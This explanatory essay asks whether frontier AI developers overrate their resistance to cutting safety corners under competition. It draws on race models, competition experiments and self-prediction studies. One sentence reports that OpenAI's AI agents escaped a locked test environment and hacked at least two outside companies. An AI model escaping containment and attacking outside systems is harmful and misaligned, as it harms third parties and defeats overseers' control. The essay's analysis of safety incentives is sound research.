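# Why AI developers may overrate their own resistance to safety failures under pressure

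## What it means to overrate one's own resistance to pressure

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence have promised, in published policies and public statements, to put safety first when it conflicts with speed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the four largest AI laboratories endorsed slower development, with safety ahead of growth even if that required sacrifices. Such a promise is partly a forecast, because the company's leaders are saying how they will act when a rival is ahead of them or investors are impatient, before they have had to do it.

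Psychologists have asked ordinary people to predict how well they would behave, then checked what they did. In *The paradox of knowing*, Dunning (2013) reviews two decades of this work, much of it from his own laboratory. People mostly expected to behave better than they did, and better than they expected others to behave. The leaders of AI companies may make the same mistake about how they will behave under pressure from rivals.

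### Developers, frameworks and pressure

A frontier AI developer ("developer" for short) is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing text to generating images. California's Senate Bill 53 defines frontier models more precisely, as those whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and classes their developers as "large" if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million (Wharton, *Developments in Accountable AI*).

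Many developers set out their promises in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A typical promise is that if tests show a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will not release it without certain safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and add that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary. However, California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and carry it out, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws. Some frameworks also contain an escape clause, which lets the developer relax a promise, for instance if rivals do not match it.

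Competitive pressure is the loss of market share, money, talent or influence that comes from being slower or more careful than rivals. Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares at valuations of several trillion dollars and needed steadily better models to justify those prices. She cited a Goldman Sachs estimate of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years, which the developers will have to earn back. Their customers can also switch to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

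*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Everyone might be safer if all developers slowed together, but a developer that slows alone risks losing its place.

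However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, cautions that competition need not reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the incentives. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. It lost government business, but within days its app topped Apple's download charts, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported. The existence of rivals is therefore not enough to show that competition pushed a developer towards a particular shortcut.

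### What counts as a safety failure

Here, a developer commits a "safety failure" when it skips or shortens planned tests, weakens a model's safeguards, or drops a promise to delay, even if nobody is harmed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, describes a common way this happens, in which a competitor announces a breakthrough and a company rushes out its own release, cutting short scheduled safety evaluations.

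Misbehaviour by an AI model is different from a safety failure in the sense used here. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. This accident would count as a safety failure only if OpenAI had left out a precaution it had said it would take.

Dropped promises are harder to judge than skipped tests, because companies also revise their policies for good reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) identifies commitments that appear to have weakened over time without clear justification, and notes that outsiders cannot easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation when a company keeps no log of its changes. Escape clauses make judging harder still, because a developer that invokes one has kept to the letter of its policy. A better way to score a forecast is to count conduct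 as a failure if the company's leaders would have called it one when they made the promise, even if the revised policy allows it.

Leaders overrate their resistance to pressure when they sincerely believe they are more likely to hold out than they really are. Outsiders can see what leaders promised and did, but hardly ever what they believed, so even a plainly broken promise does not prove that the leaders overrated themselves. They may never have meant to keep it, in which case they misled the public but did not misjudge themselves. Or they may have privately put the chance of breaking it at one in ten and been unlucky.

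### Three errors that people run together

A self-prediction is a forecast of one's own future behaviour, while a peer prediction is a forecast of how others would behave in the same situation. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a self-prediction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He believes that AI can be built safely, but writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

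Amodei's essay stops short of claiming that other companies will give in to pressure and Anthropic will not. He gives no odds for his own company or any other, and he concedes that Anthropic has made many mistakes. His condition also depends on what the company believes, so no outsider could tell when it applied. Anthropic did hold back to some extent, since Amodei disclosed a training delay in the same essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But a delay is a much smaller sacrifice than a stop, so it tests the prediction only weakly.

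Psychologists use "self-other asymmetry" for any systematic difference between how people judge or predict themselves and how they do so for others. An overconfident promise can result from at least three errors, only one of which is about other people.

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) defines overplacement as believing oneself better than others when the facts do not support it. In the paper's example, a student guesses that she got the best quiz score in the class when half the class beat her. Such a belief can be correct, since someone does get the best score.

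Overestimation here means expecting a better result than one gets, regardless of how others do. A student who thinks he answered five questions correctly, but answered only three correctly, has overestimated his score. A developer overestimates itself if it gives itself a 90% chance of keeping a promise when its real chance is 60%.

On quizzes and similar tasks, overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions. Moore and Healy found that after hard tasks people overestimate their own results but believe they did worse than others, while after easy tasks they underestimate their results but believe they did better. They argue that people have imperfect information about themselves and even less about others, so their guesses shift towards what they expected beforehand, and guesses about others shift more. In moral conduct, the two errors seem to occur together. Dunning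 describes this as the holier-than-thou effect, in which people predict that they are more likely than their peers to do the right thing and then fall short of the prediction. Students, for example, overpredicted their own purchases of charity daffodils by 40 percentage points.

The remaining error is underestimating how much a situation will change one's behavior. Dunning describes a study in which students read about a research assistant who spills a box of jigsaw pieces, and estimated how likely they and others would be to help, either alone or in a group of three. The researchers then staged the scene with other students.

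| | Alone | In a group of three | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction | about 90% | about 90% | about none |
| Peer prediction | 72% | 50% | 22 points |
| Actual helping | 50% | 23% | 27 points |

The peer predictions were too generous in both versions, by 22 points and then by 27. But they were nearly right about the effect of the group, which the self-predictions did not reflect at all. So people can misjudge how good others are and still correctly predict how a situation will affect them. For developers, understanding the effect of the situation may matter more, because the situation changes between making a promise and having to keep it.

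A developer can also be better than its rivals and still make the last two errors. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies, and Anthropic received the highest overall grade. The index also lists Anthropic among four developers that had weakened or voided pledges to pause. Anthropic's pledge dated from 2023. If Anthropic's leaders believed their company was the most careful of the nine, the graders agreed with them, but the grade doesn't show whether those leaders foresaw what they would do with the pledge.

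### Five developers and one promise

In a hypothetical case, five developers each promise to finish a set of safety tests before releasing their next model, even if a rival releases first. Each puts its own chance of keeping the promise at 90% and each rival's at 50%.

The average self-prediction is 90% and the average peer prediction is 50%. Both averages describe the same five firms, so they cannot both be right, and this is clear before the outcome is known. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, call the general pattern "logically and statistically suspect" for this reason. But the firms might be overrating themselves or underrating their rivals, and only the outcome can show which.

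| Firms that keep the promise | Self-predictions (90%) | Peer predictions (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 10 points too low | 50 points too low |
| 4 of 5 | 10 points too high | 30 points too low |
| 3 of 5 | 30 points too high | 10 points too low |
| 2 of 5 | 50 points too high | 10 points too high |

Suppose each of five firms gives itself a 90% chance of keeping a safety commitment under pressure and gives its rivals a 50% chance. If three of the five (60%) keep it, the self-predictions were 30 points too high and the peer predictions 10 points too low. The self-predictions would have been closer to the actual rate if each firm had given itself the same odds as its rivals.

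A developer may know things about itself that its rivals do not, such as the character of its board, and this could justify a single firm's higher confidence in itself. The three firms that kept their word may feel vindicated. But inside knowledge ought to make some firms more confident than outsiders are and others less so, so it can't by itself explain why all five rated themselves 40 points higher.

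Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted things happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 90%, the prediction comes true about nine times in ten. People often do far worse. In studies that Moore and Healy cite, researchers asked people for a range that had a 90% chance of containing some number, such as the length of the Nile, and the range contained the true figure less than half the time.

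Checking calibration takes many more than five forecasts. If each firm's true chance of keeping the promise were 90%, and the five decisions were independent, there would still be about an 8% chance that three or fewer firms would keep it. The probability that exactly three firms would keep it is a little over four times as high if the true chance is 50% as it is if the true chance is 90%. The decisions would probably not be independent, however, because one firm's early release puts more pressure on the others. Broken promises would therefore tend to cluster, and the five firms would provide less evidence than five independent trials.

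Now a sixth developer makes the same promise and wants a starting estimate of how likely it is to keep it. The earlier five are its reference class, a set of comparable past cases whose outcomes are known. The share that kept the promise, 60%, is the base rate. The sixth developer may have reasons to estimate higher or lower, but it has to give them, and they should be reasons that the two developers that broke the promise could not equally have given. Choosing the reference class also takes judgement. Including airlines or drug companies that once made safety promises would supply more cases, but those cases would be less similar.

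The same five firms can show why the situation matters. Suppose they had made the promise a year earlier, when no rival was close to a release, and all five had kept it. Asked beforehand, each would have put its chance of keeping the promise at 90% in both the quiet year and the contested one. The true figures are 100% and 60%. After the quiet year, every firm has a perfect record and good reason to think its forecast was, if anything, too low. But keeping the promise that year required no sacrifice, so the record is very weak evidence of how the firm will behave when a rival is about to release.

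### What kinds of evidence exist

No one has tested this case in an experiment on AI developers. An experimenter would have to ask developers in advance for their odds of resisting pressure, put some of them under more pressure than others, and compare the odds with what the developers did.

Some of the evidence comes from mathematical models of races and from laboratory games. In the closest of these, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants repeatedly chose between "safe" and "unsafe" development against an opponent, and risked their own winnings. Other experiments compare people's predictions about themselves with their behaviour, but the participants are mostly students and the stakes are small. In surveys, professionals rate themselves, their colleagues and their employers, but there is usually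 no record of conduct to compare with their answers. There is also disputed research on moral licensing, the idea that a past good deed or a good self-image makes a later bad deed more likely.

Evidence about organisations fits AI developers more closely, since a developer is a company with investors and a board, and the person who makes a promise may not be the one who has to keep it. Firms and public bodies outside AI have left records of what they said they would do and what followed. AI developers themselves have been audited. For example, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies' practices against the commitments they made in 2023. Such audits cover the right companies under real pressure, but they lack a forecast to compare with the results, because the companies did not say how likely they thought they were to keep their commitments.

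## Models and experiments on whether competition worsens conduct

If competition hardly changes how people behave, a developer that ignores it will make only slightly worse forecasts of its own conduct. Economists and philosophers have built models of technology races to work out what a self-interested team would do. Researchers have put people into contests and markets and counted how many cheated, kept money that could have gone to charity or, in one famous experiment, let a mouse die.

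### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so any added safety slows a team by the same amount. When µ is large, capability usually decides the race, but when µ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by reducing safety.

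After the race, only the winner's precautions matter. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it builds a working AI itself, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team would gain by changing its own. In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all the teams are at safety level s and one lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would win one time in n anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams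 stop lowering safety when the gain equals this loss, at s = µ/(en), or stay at full safety if that figure is 1 or more.

Suppose that µ is 2, enmity is 1 and five teams all start at full safety. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. Because it wins only one race in five, the added risk lowers its expected payoff by only a fifth of a point. Each team therefore benefits from cutting safety until it falls to 0.4, where a win is worth so much less that the gain is also a fifth of a point. The chance of disaster is then 60%. With two teams, the added risk lowers the expected payoff by half a point, which cancels the gain, so both teams stay at full safety. Having more teams makes the race more dangerous here because each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter.

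The same numbers give these chances of disaster when the teams know more:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities does harm because it lets teams work out when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it lowers its safety until the runner-up no longer wants to overtake it. At enmity 1, its safety then equals its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead runs a 70% risk of disaster, while one that is a full point ahead takes every precaution. A team with the same values would therefore look responsible with a long lead and reckless with a short one.

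Some of these results depend on the model's settings. Halving the enmity cuts the risk for five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%. If skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams makes the race safer, because the best of five is rarely weak enough to have cut corners. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, the formula gives a 3% risk for two teams and about 1% for five.

All the teams in this model follow the same rule, so a team that expects its rivals to cut corners in some position must expect that it would do the same in their place. The model assumes this similarity, so it can't show how alike real developers are. It also leaves out lawsuits, regulators and customers who value reliability. It calculates how strong the temptation to cut corners is under stated conditions, but a real company could resist it.

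### Whether one firm's promise can slow the others

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) applies a similar trade-off to companies. Firms in its model divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of arriving first, while spending on safety delays arrival but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms everybody. The model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that doom is possible, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), the University of Chicago school where two of the economists work.

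A firm that moves money from speed to safety lowers only its own chance of winning, while its rivals share the benefit because doom would strike them too. As more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger part of the pool goes to speed, and the risk rises. But the number of firms alone doesn't reliably predict the risk. In an earlier model by one of the same economists, Polborn (2025), danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and further competitors make everyone less reckless. Even players in that model who care less about winning, such as a cautious developer, choose the same level of activity as their rivals, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last.

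Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that above a critical number of firms, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains, in the Harris School of Public Policy account, that doom would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could be why people in the industry warn about a race while taking part in it. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra days earlier, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

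*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues further that a shared catastrophe counts equally against racing and holding back, so it doesn't affect each side's decision. That seems right only if catastrophe is about equally likely whoever wins the race. A developer that believes it is safer than its rivals would deny this and conclude that it ought to win. If it has overrated its own safety, that mistake gives it another reason to hurry.

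Others deny that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in the racer's own interest, because it endangers the racer too, brings smaller rewards than its supporters expect and makes opponents more likely to race. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic also rejects the comparison. If they are right, a developer has more room to hold back than in the models above, although its leaders could still act as if they had none.

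The Chicago model also suggests that if one firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This is probably because a firm facing a slower rival gives up less when it spends on safety.

But rivals have no reason to slow down if they expect the firm to break its promise and speed up again as soon as someone overtakes it. Each of the five hypothetical developers described earlier would expect its own promise to slow the race, while the other four would think the promise as likely to be broken as kept. So a developer that overrates its own resistance may also overrate how much its promise influences rivals. A commitment device, an advance arrangement that penalizes breaking a promise or makes it impossible, would help because rivals could rely on it without trusting the developer's character.

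Even a promise that others believe may achieve little if only one firm makes it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If the developers race, the period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that sets the same research pace for all three lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partway, and their response depends on how the prize is structured.

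Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as illustrative. He set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. His model therefore can't confirm that real developers feel that much pressure, but it does show how much they would have to feel to behave this way. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard by about 0.083. Impatience and indifference to the harm to others would lead a developer to give up less than a tenth of that reduction, so the wish to beat the others has to account for the rest.

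Developers may also abandon restraint when the danger is greatest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can pause or advance at any moment while safety research progresses at a steady rate. When the firms are level, both pause if their technology is only somewhat more advanced than safety research can handle, but both race if it is far more advanced. The model assumes that each further step into danger adds no more risk than the one before, so firms already deep in danger have little to gain by stopping. A developer that paused at the first warning would be wrong to take that as proof that it would pause later.

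### Mice, money and repeated choices

The models assume that people follow their incentives. Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, tested whether trading makes people more willing to harm a third party. Some participants chose once between receiving €10 and saving a mouse's life. Others bargained in pairs for ten rounds over how to split €20, and a mouse died if they agreed. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died without the experiment, and the experimenters bought and kept the ones that participants saved. Of the 124 people who chose alone, 46% took the €10, while 72% of the 36 sellers in the bargaining pairs accepted €10 or less.

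But the market group also had ten rounds in which to give in, while the others had one. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, tested the effects of the market and of repetition separately. They had 404 students in Zurich choose between up to 20 Swiss francs, for themselves or to split with a partner, and a 60-franc donation towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. Some bargained and others decided without a market, either once or over ten rounds. The table gives the share willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less, based on each person's lowest price.

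| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41% | 69% |
| Market | 42% | 75% |

The market had no significant effect, but the share rose sharply when people chose repeatedly. Part of the rise occurs because someone with ten chances to slip is more likely to slip at least once. But when Bartling and colleagues classified people by their median price over the ten rounds, the share was still 57% in both versions, well above the share among those who chose once.

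Conduct did not get steadily worse from round to round. About 40% of the students who made ten decisions without a market named the same price every time, and they gave up the donation about as often as people who chose once. The rest changed their price between rounds. Based on the highest price each of them named, 42% would have given up the donation for 10 francs or less, compared with 89% based on the lowest. Bartling and his co-authors suggest that moral licensing may explain this, but they did not design the experiment to test it. Only one round, drawn at random, counted for payment, which may also have made each choice feel less serious.

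Both experiments require a buyer and a seller to agree, so they are more like a developer and a customer making a deal at someone else's expense than like two developers racing each other. The finding about repetition is more useful, because a developer that promises to complete its safety tests has to keep that promise at every release.

### Forty-five ways to test the same question

*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) reports 45 experiments, each designed by an independent research team to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. The researchers used many designs because one experiment can mislead. They chose the 45 at random from 95 submissions and ran them online with 18,123 people, about 400 per design. Every design had a competitive version and a control version.

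In one design, participants earned 10 pence for each puzzle they reported solving, and could lie about the number. The competitive version added a 70-pence bonus for reporting more than a randomly chosen opponent. In another design, the fastest worker in a group of 25 won £10, and everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. In a third, the only prizes were symbolic medals, and participants could then raise or reduce the money of others in their group.

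On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, with a Cohen's d of about −0.085. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person from the competitive groups would behave worse than a random person from the control groups about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.147 to −0.022, so the true average could be close to zero.

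Results differed between designs by more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects varied with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten and worsen it by more than a "small" effect in about a quarter.

The average is somewhat uncertain. The half of the designs that other teams had rated highest showed no clear effect. In four designs, people dropped out of the two versions at different rates, and excluding those four shrinks the average to about −0.065. The participants were also anonymous strangers online, playing for small sums.

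The designs most relevant to AI developers are those in which bad behaviour helps someone win. Lying about puzzles did this, but donating little after the contest was over could not affect who won, so that design tested whether competition makes people less generous in general. Competition rewarded the bad behaviour in 26 of the 45 designs, and skipping safety tests to release sooner belongs with these. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference in harm between the 26 and the rest, though one might expect more harm where bad behaviour is rewarded. They warn that they had too few designs to detect a difference reliably.

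### Groups are more competitive than individuals

Nearly all of these participants acted for themselves, whereas a developer's chief executive acts for a company. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, reviewed 130 comparisons between individuals and groups in games where players could cooperate or compete. Groups were generally more competitive. The gap was wider when members decided together, when the players could talk freely and when their interests conflicted severely. It was narrower when the opponent reciprocated the group's cooperation or competition.

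A later experiment points to one reason. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, had 236 female students play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, each against someone across the room. Half played for themselves and half as members of three-person groups that would share their winnings. Some expected to discuss their decision afterwards with the people on their own side, while the others expected it to stay private.

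| Share choosing to compete | Individuals | Group members |
|---|---|---|
| Decision stays private | 17% | 26% |
| Must discuss it with own side | 14% | 50% |

Having to answer to their own side nearly doubled competition among group members but made no real difference among individuals. The difference between these effects was only just significant (p = 0.041), so their sizes are uncertain. The direction fits what participants reported, since group members were far more likely than individuals to think their side wanted them to compete.

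A chief executive answers to a board, investors and staff, and in this sense always acts for a group, but that group does not necessarily put winning above everything else. If a company's staff and board prefer caution, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* seem to, answering to them could make the chief executive more likely to keep a promise. A leader forecasting the company's conduct would need to know what those people will want once a rival is ahead, which may differ from what they want now.

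### From small effects to a few large firms

Huber's average of −0.085, across thousands of people, is perhaps reassuring for any single decision. Suppose a developer with no competitors would keep a promise on 90% of the occasions that tested it. If competition shifts its conduct by Huber's average, and the shift follows a bell curve, it will keep the promise on about 88% of them.

A developer with a 90% chance of keeping its promise at each release has only a 35% chance of keeping it through ten releases, and an 88% chance each time gives 29%. Most of the danger comes from facing the test ten times. A leader who pictures one hard decision and answers "90%" may be right about that decision but far too confident about keeping the promise through all ten. In one of the harsher designs, with an effect of about −0.4, the developer would keep its promise on roughly 81% of occasions and would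 have about a 12% chance of keeping it through ten releases.

This calculation treats the ten occasions as independent, which is probably too pessimistic. If a company has resisted nine times, that is some evidence that it will resist the tenth. Among the Zurich students who decided alone, two in five were similarly consistent and never changed their price over ten rounds.

The experiments can't show whether the effect of competition on a developer is closer to −0.085 or −0.4, or outside that range. A company with billions of dollars at stake has far more to gain from cutting a corner than someone playing for 70 pence. It also has more to lose, because it has regulators, lawyers and a public reputation to consider, which the online participants did not. Laboratory studies mostly leave out the process Armstrong and his co-authors describe, in which teams keep trimming their safety a little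 in response to one another. When there are only a few developers, one early release can change the situation for all of them, and an average over independent strangers doesn't capture that effect.

Fernández Domingos and Han ran a race experiment that comes closer to a developer's position, and they traced unsafe choices to falling behind. A developer that makes its promises while leading the race is therefore predicting its conduct from the position where those promises are easiest to keep.

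## Experiments that compare what people predict with what they do

A leader who promises to keep testing after a rival pulls ahead has to imagine a situation the company has not yet faced. Psychologists have measured how well ordinary people do this.

### Daffodils and prisoners

Epley and Dunning tested whether people who think they are more generous than their peers overrate themselves or underrate their peers. They asked people to predict their own behavior and their peers', then counted how many acted generously.

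*Science Behind Holier Than Thou* (2010), an interview with Dunning, describes a study in which researchers questioned about 250 students a month before a charity daffodil sale. 83% of the students expected to buy a flower, and they predicted that 56% of their peers would. Only 43% bought one, so the students' predictions were 40 percentage points too high for themselves and 13 points too high for their peers. At least 48% of the students who expected to buy a daffodil did not.

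In a laboratory version of the prisoner's dilemma, 84% of participants said they would cooperate with their partner. They predicted that 64% of others would cooperate, and 61% of the players did. Their predictions about others were only 3 points too high, while their predictions about themselves were 23 points too high. According to Dunning's overview in The Psychologist, a British magazine, people also overestimate how likely they are to volunteer for an unpleasant experiment to spare a ten-year-old girl from it.

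Apart from any excess optimism they share as a group, people seem to know little better than outsiders which of them will follow through. Dunning notes that in a voting study, strangers who knew five facts about a person were about as accurate as that person in predicting whether the person would vote. Supervisors and peers also predicted surgical trainees' final exam results better than the trainees did. Inside knowledge may therefore help a developer's leaders predict its behavior less than they suppose, although outsiders can probably judge a trainee's skill more easily than a company's internal politics.

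Some of the students may have said they would buy a daffodil because it sounded good, without much believing it. Predicting a purchase didn't require them to spend any money. Developers have a stronger reason to say what sounds good, since customers and regulators are listening.

### Influences that people leave out

In the jigsaw experiment described earlier, students foresaw that being in a group would make others less likely to help, but thought it would make no difference to their own behaviour. *Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own* (Jarrett, 2012) summarises two more studies that Emily Balcetis and Dunning ran with the same design. In one, students watched a funny video or a boring one and could then give part of their participation fee to charity. Those in a bad mood gave 23% less. In the other, students marked their own quizzes and cheated more when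 they were anonymous.

A separate set of students only made predictions. They expected mood and anonymity to affect their peers, though less than they really did, and expected neither to affect themselves. A few of them may have been right about themselves, since some people probably give the same amount in any mood, but they can't all have been, because mood and anonymity changed what the average student did.

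Anonymity may be the most relevant of these influences to a developer. Outsiders rarely see whether a company has shortened an internal test, so how careful it is now could depend partly on who is watching. Leaders who attribute their care to character would overlook this when predicting their own behavior.

Dunning calls the underlying habit "misguided exceptionalism". People expect outside forces, such as the opinions of a crowd, to influence others, but expect that they themselves will do what they intend. Students predicting their own exam results, for instance, rely heavily on the score they are aiming for, but when predicting someone else's they rely on that person's past results, which are a better guide. A developer's leaders could make the same mistake by forecasting their own conduct from their company's mission and a rival's conduct from the rival's record.

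Working adults sometimes overestimate how much the situation affects behaviour instead. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes research by Dungan, Young and Waytz on why people report wrongdoing at work. In a survey of 150 people from many professions, participants expected organisational factors to matter much more than they appeared to. They were poor at predicting how much concern for others and loyalty mattered. A survey about motives for whistle-blowing doesn't show that people foresee how pressure will affect them, but it gives a developer with unusually conscientious staff some reason for confidence.

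### An unethical request from someone in charge

*On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) tested what people do when an authority asks for something plainly wrong, a pressure that students in the daffodil sale study did not face. At the University of Palermo, a psychologist told each student about an earlier study in which people spent 24 hours in sensory isolation and suffered anxiety, depression and hallucinations. He said he had forbidden some of them to leave when they asked. He wanted to repeat the study for 72 hours, and admitted that his career mattered more to him than anyone's safety. Then he told the student to write an enthusiastic message recruiting other students, without mentioning the dangers.

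One hundred students read a detailed description of this scene, and 86% said they would refuse. Of another hundred who went through it, 21% refused, and all the others wrote in the glowing language the psychologist had asked for. The margin of error on the 65-point gap between predicted and actual refusals is about ten points either way.

The pressure on them was mild. They had already received their €4 payment and could keep it if they withdrew. The psychologist made no threats and did not argue with anyone who refused.

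Bocchiaro and Zimbardo took the design from an earlier experiment they had helped to run at a Dutch university. Of the 149 students in that experiment, 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported the experimenter to a higher authority. When the researchers asked 138 others to predict their own behaviour, only 4% thought they would comply.

| Situation | Self-prediction | Peer prediction | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
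| Buying a charity daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Refusing the request, Palermo | 86% | not measured | 21% |
| Refusing or reporting it, Dutch university | 96% | not given here | 23% |

The self-predictions range from 83% to 96%, while the actual rates range from 21% to 61%, so the predictions tell us very little about how hard a situation will be. If developers resemble these students, a leader who claims to be 90% sure of keeping a promise is saying roughly what any well-meaning person would say about any promise. Nobody should take that figure as a sign that the leader has thought about the particular pressure to come.

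Bocchiaro and Zimbardo urge some caution about the gap between prediction and behaviour in Palermo. Asking "What would you do?" may have hinted to the predictors that something was wrong and that they ought to do something extraordinary. In the laboratory, some students may have liked the psychologist and thought they were doing him a favour. But people facing a real temptation also get no hint that it is a test, so this difference between predicting and acting would exist outside the laboratory too.

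The researchers also changed the situation for four further groups of a hundred students:

| What changed | Share refusing |
|---|---|
| Two other people in the room refused first | 76% |
| The psychologist also demanded attendance at a series of long meetings | 59% |
| The student had just refused a different unethical request | 42% |
| The student heard that the previous participant had refused | 26% |
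| Nothing | 21% |

The share of students who refused more than tripled when they saw two people refuse, but it did not change significantly when they only heard about someone who had refused. A developer also usually hears about a rival's restraint from a distance, so objections from colleagues in the same meeting could affect its decisions more than news that another company has delayed a release.

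One student thought the isolation research was valuable but refused to avoid attending the meetings, so not every refusal was a matter of principle. The group that had already refused one unethical request became more likely to refuse again, the opposite of what moral licensing would predict. The researchers had excluded five students who agreed to the first request, but that is too few to explain the difference.

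Having other refusers in the room made more difference than personality did. The researchers scored each student on right-wing authoritarianism, which includes a tendency to submit to established authority. They estimated that a typical student had a 21% chance of refusing the basic request. The chance was about 28% for a student whose score was well below average (by one standard deviation), and about 77% for a typical student with two refusers in the room.

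This experiment resembles the situation of a developer's employees more than that of its chief executive, because a manager can ask employees to approve a shortened test. Leaders who forecast the company's conduct by assuming that staff will object are relying on the same kind of prediction that proved wrong in Palermo.

Predictions about other people can also fail badly. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, a scientist told participants to give a stranger what they thought were increasingly severe electric shocks. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo recall that psychiatrists predicted about 1% would give the maximum shock, but on average 65% did. Few psychiatrists had seen anything like Milgram's experiment, whereas students have seen enough charity sales to know roughly how their friends respond to them. Forecasts of how rival developers will behave in an unprecedented race may be more like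 the psychiatrists' predictions than the students'.

### Facing a tough opponent

Kristina Diekmann, Ann Tenbrunsel and Adam Galinsky studied competitive pressure more directly in *From self-prediction to self-defeat* (2003). They asked negotiators how they would behave towards a very competitive opponent, and the negotiators expected to become more competitive. In two further studies, people who expected such an opponent became less competitive. They set worse reservation prices (the worst terms they would accept) before negotiating, then made less demanding counteroffers and ended up with worse deals. A fourth study collected forecasts and behaviour from the same people and found the same kind of mismatch.

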